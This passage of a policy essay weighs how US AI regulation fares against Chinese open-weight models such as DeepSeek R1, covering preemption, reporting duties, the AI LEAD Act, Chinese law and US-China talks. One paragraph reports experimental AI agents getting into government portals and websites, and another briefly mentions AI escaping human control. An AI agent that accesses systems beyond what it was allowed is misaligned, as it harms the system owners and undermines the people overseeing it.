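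OpenAI came closer to the full argument a month later, in a submission to the White House by its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025). The company wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). It wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and work with companies through a voluntary partnership, to neutralize the benefit China might get from American companies' compliance with "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in the states at the time.

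OpenAI had an obvious interest in federal preemption of state laws, since it competes with DeepSeek and would have had to obey those laws. But Just Security lists preemption among the main themes of the submissions that companies, think tanks and other groups sent to the White House.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that differing state rules would help China win the AI race. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote was a poor test of the argument about foreign models, because the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on matters such as deepfakes and children's safety, and many opponents objected mainly to losing those laws. California enacted SB 53 three months later.

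The competitive argument outlasted the moratorium. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have replaced the main state laws with federal duties.

### Whether foreign models really offer the same capabilities

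Foreign developers catch up, and in mid-2026 they lagged by roughly four to eight months on average, though the gap varied widely between capabilities. Kimi K3 could take over a simulated corporate network but could not write the browser exploits that the strongest models could. American companies that kept their models from writing such exploits were therefore withholding an ability that criminals could not get from Kimi K3 at that time.

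*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. CNAS thinks rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. It counts seven Chinese developers with formidable systems: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published three, each weeks or months late.

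This way of measuring risk also helps regulators decide which domestic rules are worth having. For each dangerous capability, they can check whether an open model anywhere already has it. Requiring American companies to withhold that capability still protects people if no open model has it, but otherwise stops only those who can't or don't bother to switch models.

CNAS attributes the most significant risks to China's political system. That makes sense for censorship and espionage, but an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal who wants help with an attack.

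The tests of R1 and Kimi K3 showed that the premise about safeguards is mostly right. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after R1's release, described R1's push toward open reasoning models as its most significant effect on American policy. Still, companies can stop releasing their best models openly, as Alibaba has partly done.

### Risks that don't depend on foreign models

The argument fails for risks other than the misuse of models people can download. Some rules aim to find out how fast AI is advancing, which Toner calls a frontier target in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. For frontier targets, a government can concentrate on the few developers with the biggest training runs. Toner contrasts these with fixed-capability targets, such as keeping amateurs from making smallpox, where the spread that Pilz and colleagues described keeps increasing the number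 of developers to control.

Accidents at the leading companies don't depend on foreign models either. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, which adds that similar reports about other laboratories followed. A rule that made American companies contain their experimental models better would reduce this risk even if no Chinese company followed it.

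The cost of domestic rules depends on what they require. If a company employed ten people at $500,000 a year each to write the reports and risk frameworks that SB 53 demands, it would spend $5 million a year, or about 1% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. For Anthropic, with annualized revenue of more than $65 billion, it would be less than 0.01%. China seems unlikely to gain much from costs this small. Rules that delay a release or expose a company to large lawsuits could cost far more.

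### Buying time to prepare

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also gives the best reason for regulating leading developers even when others will catch up. Like Pilz and colleagues, she sees the period before a dangerous capability spreads as time to prepare, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment or develop broader vaccines.

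Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed preventing misuse by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She accepts all three as part of a wider strategy but thinks they can't keep a capability from spreading indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar comparison, noting that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because bombs depend on a scarce physical material.

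The case for adapting to the spread of AI capabilities predates R1. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They wanted governments to put more effort into reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

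For Ball and Ramakrishnan, the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand risks before clearly dangerous models appear. Duties on domestic developers help with this because those developers are the first to see the risks coming. Companies can learn a great deal from their own tests, but without a reporting duty they decide how much to share.

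### What a one-month delay costs and buys

Suppose an American company is about to release a closed model with a new capability, such as reliably breaking into hospital networks. A Chinese company will publish an open-weight model with the same capability some months later. A new rule delays the American release by one month while the government tests the model. The government learns about the capability on the planned release date with or without the rule, but the rule means customers get the model a month later.

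| Months, counted from the planned release date | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| American company is the only seller, no delay | 4 | 8 |
| American company is the only seller, with delay | 3 | 7 |
| Time to prepare for the open model, no delay | 4 | 8 |
| Time to prepare, with delay, if the Chinese company doesn't need the American model | 4 | 8 |
| Time to prepare, with delay, if it can't finish without the American model's outputs | 5 | 9 |

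The second row assumes that the delay doesn't slow the Chinese company. The American company then loses a quarter of its time alone in the market with a four-month lag, and an eighth with an eight-month lag. The rule is therefore more expensive when competitors are closer. If the new model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a month's delay would cost it about $540 million in sales, roughly a hundred times the yearly cost of the ten employees in the earlier example. But the delays don't necessarily add up from one model to the next, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the current one.

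In return, defenders get a month before the company's customers can use X. The delay gives them extra time to prepare for the open model only if the Chinese company depends on the American company. The evidence on distillation suggests that Chinese developers partly depend on the outputs of American models, so defenders likely gain some time, but less than a month.

A duty to report could give defenders more time to prepare than delaying a release would, with less burden on the company. If the company discovers X two months before the planned release and has to tell the government at once, the time to prepare rises from four months to six, or from eight to ten, and the company can still release on schedule. The government could then reserve its power to delay releases for cases where the report is alarming and defenders could make good use of an extra month.

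Even ten months is a short time for most institutions to respond. Software companies can fix a known flaw in days or weeks, but DoorDash said it would need six months to replace one AI model built into a larger system. The Commerce Department took nineteen months to restrict rented chips after a House committee recommended it. The buffer is long enough for emergency repairs but usually too short for new legislation, so governments would have to plan and fund their defences before they received a warning. The state laws require developers to report, but they don't require hospitals or power companies to act on the reports.

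Toner admits that the strategy may fail. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case there would be no buffer. She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### Ways to reach foreign developers

A government that wants more than a delay has to influence the foreign developers or the intermediaries between them and their users. The simplest way is to make access to its market conditional on safety duties. This can work on a company that wants customers, as DeepSeek's commitments to Italy's consumer regulator showed. But a developer earns nothing from companies that run its downloaded weights, so it would lose no revenue from them if the United States closed its market.

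Legislators can also require foreign developers to appoint a domestic agent to deal with the courts. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make foreign developers designate an agent in the United States before making an AI system available there. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents. A developer without an agent could not deploy its systems in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

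The agent would only receive court papers, so it would be less useful than the representative that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to appoint. The bill also doesn't define "foreign developer" or what counts as making a system available, so it's unclear whether putting weights on a public website would count. Even if it did, an American injunction would be hard to enforce in Hangzhou.

The bill's liability rule is more promising because it applies to someone under American jurisdiction. Suppose a clinic in Ohio builds a chatbot on R1, and a defect in the model causes the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose to a patient. Normally, using the model as intended would not in itself make the clinic liable for the defect. But if an American court had no jurisdiction over DeepSeek, the clinic could be liable to the same extent as DeepSeek would have been. The clinic could then seek reimbursement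 from DeepSeek, but it would be unlikely to get it.

Businesses would therefore have a reason to test foreign models, insure against their defects or choose a developer that can pay damages. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would cover R1, and it would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment, even over earlier conduct. According to BillTrack50, the last action on the bill was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. But liability does little to deter a criminal who downloads R1 and runs it at home, because he is already breaking the law and probably could not pay for the damage.

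Cloud companies and app stores also stand between developers and users. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to set best practices for testing the security of cloud-hosted models from untrusted developers. A host can watch for abuse, close accounts and filter requests, as DeepSeek does on its own service. Rules for hosts would cover many users of the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run R1. They would not cover a group with its own servers or a host in another country, and they would become less effective as smaller models improve.

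Chip controls are better suited to slowing the next frontier model than to controlling existing ones. Once a model's weights are public, users need only enough chips to run it, and many already have them. Toner calls the controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build the largest clusters. A government could also offer chips in exchange for safety tests, as Belfield proposed before R1, though the American rules contain no such offer.

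### What DeepSeek must do under Chinese law

The Chinese government can regulate DeepSeek directly, and already does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data, prevent prohibited content such as calls to overthrow the state, and correct a model that produces it. If a service can influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithms with the authorities.

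A 2024 technical standard describes how to do the assessment. A company needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It tests the model on a sample of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, mostly about politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. Under the standard, companies should also pay attention to the possible use of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no comparable test for those dangers.

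Chinese law is therefore stricter than American law about what DeepSeek's chatbot may say, but does little about the catastrophic risks that American laws address. It also regulates the service more than the weights. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop a model but don't offer it to the public in China. DeepSeek does offer its models there, but someone abroad who runs R1 can leave out the keyword filter and the labels that China has required on AI-generated content since September 2025.

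In December 2024, a month before R1's release, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. Leading American companies and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek, had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories also agreed to define a level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. The Chinese commitments contain no such limit, and nobody can fine a company for breaking them.

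### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, began to discuss shared rules in 2026. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026: *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (Stan, 2026: *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026: *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

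*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is the part most relevant to DeepSeek, because testing an open-weight model is fully useful only before release. But exchanging practices would not oblige either government to make its companies adopt them.

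The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Veja wrote that day that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

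America's efforts to slow China's AI companies may make agreement on safety harder. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Because Washington was also asking Beijing to cooperate on safety, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that safety rules were another way to slow their companies down.

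The American and Chinese governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, who could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. Experts from both countries, who have met since 2019 through Brookings and Tsinghua University, have explored whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by such groups. An agreement could require developers to test open-weight models for a short list of dangerous capabilities and withhold the weights of any model that failed, without requiring either country to stop competing in AI. Beijing could enforce that rule on DeepSeek's next model, but neither government could recall the existing copies of R1.
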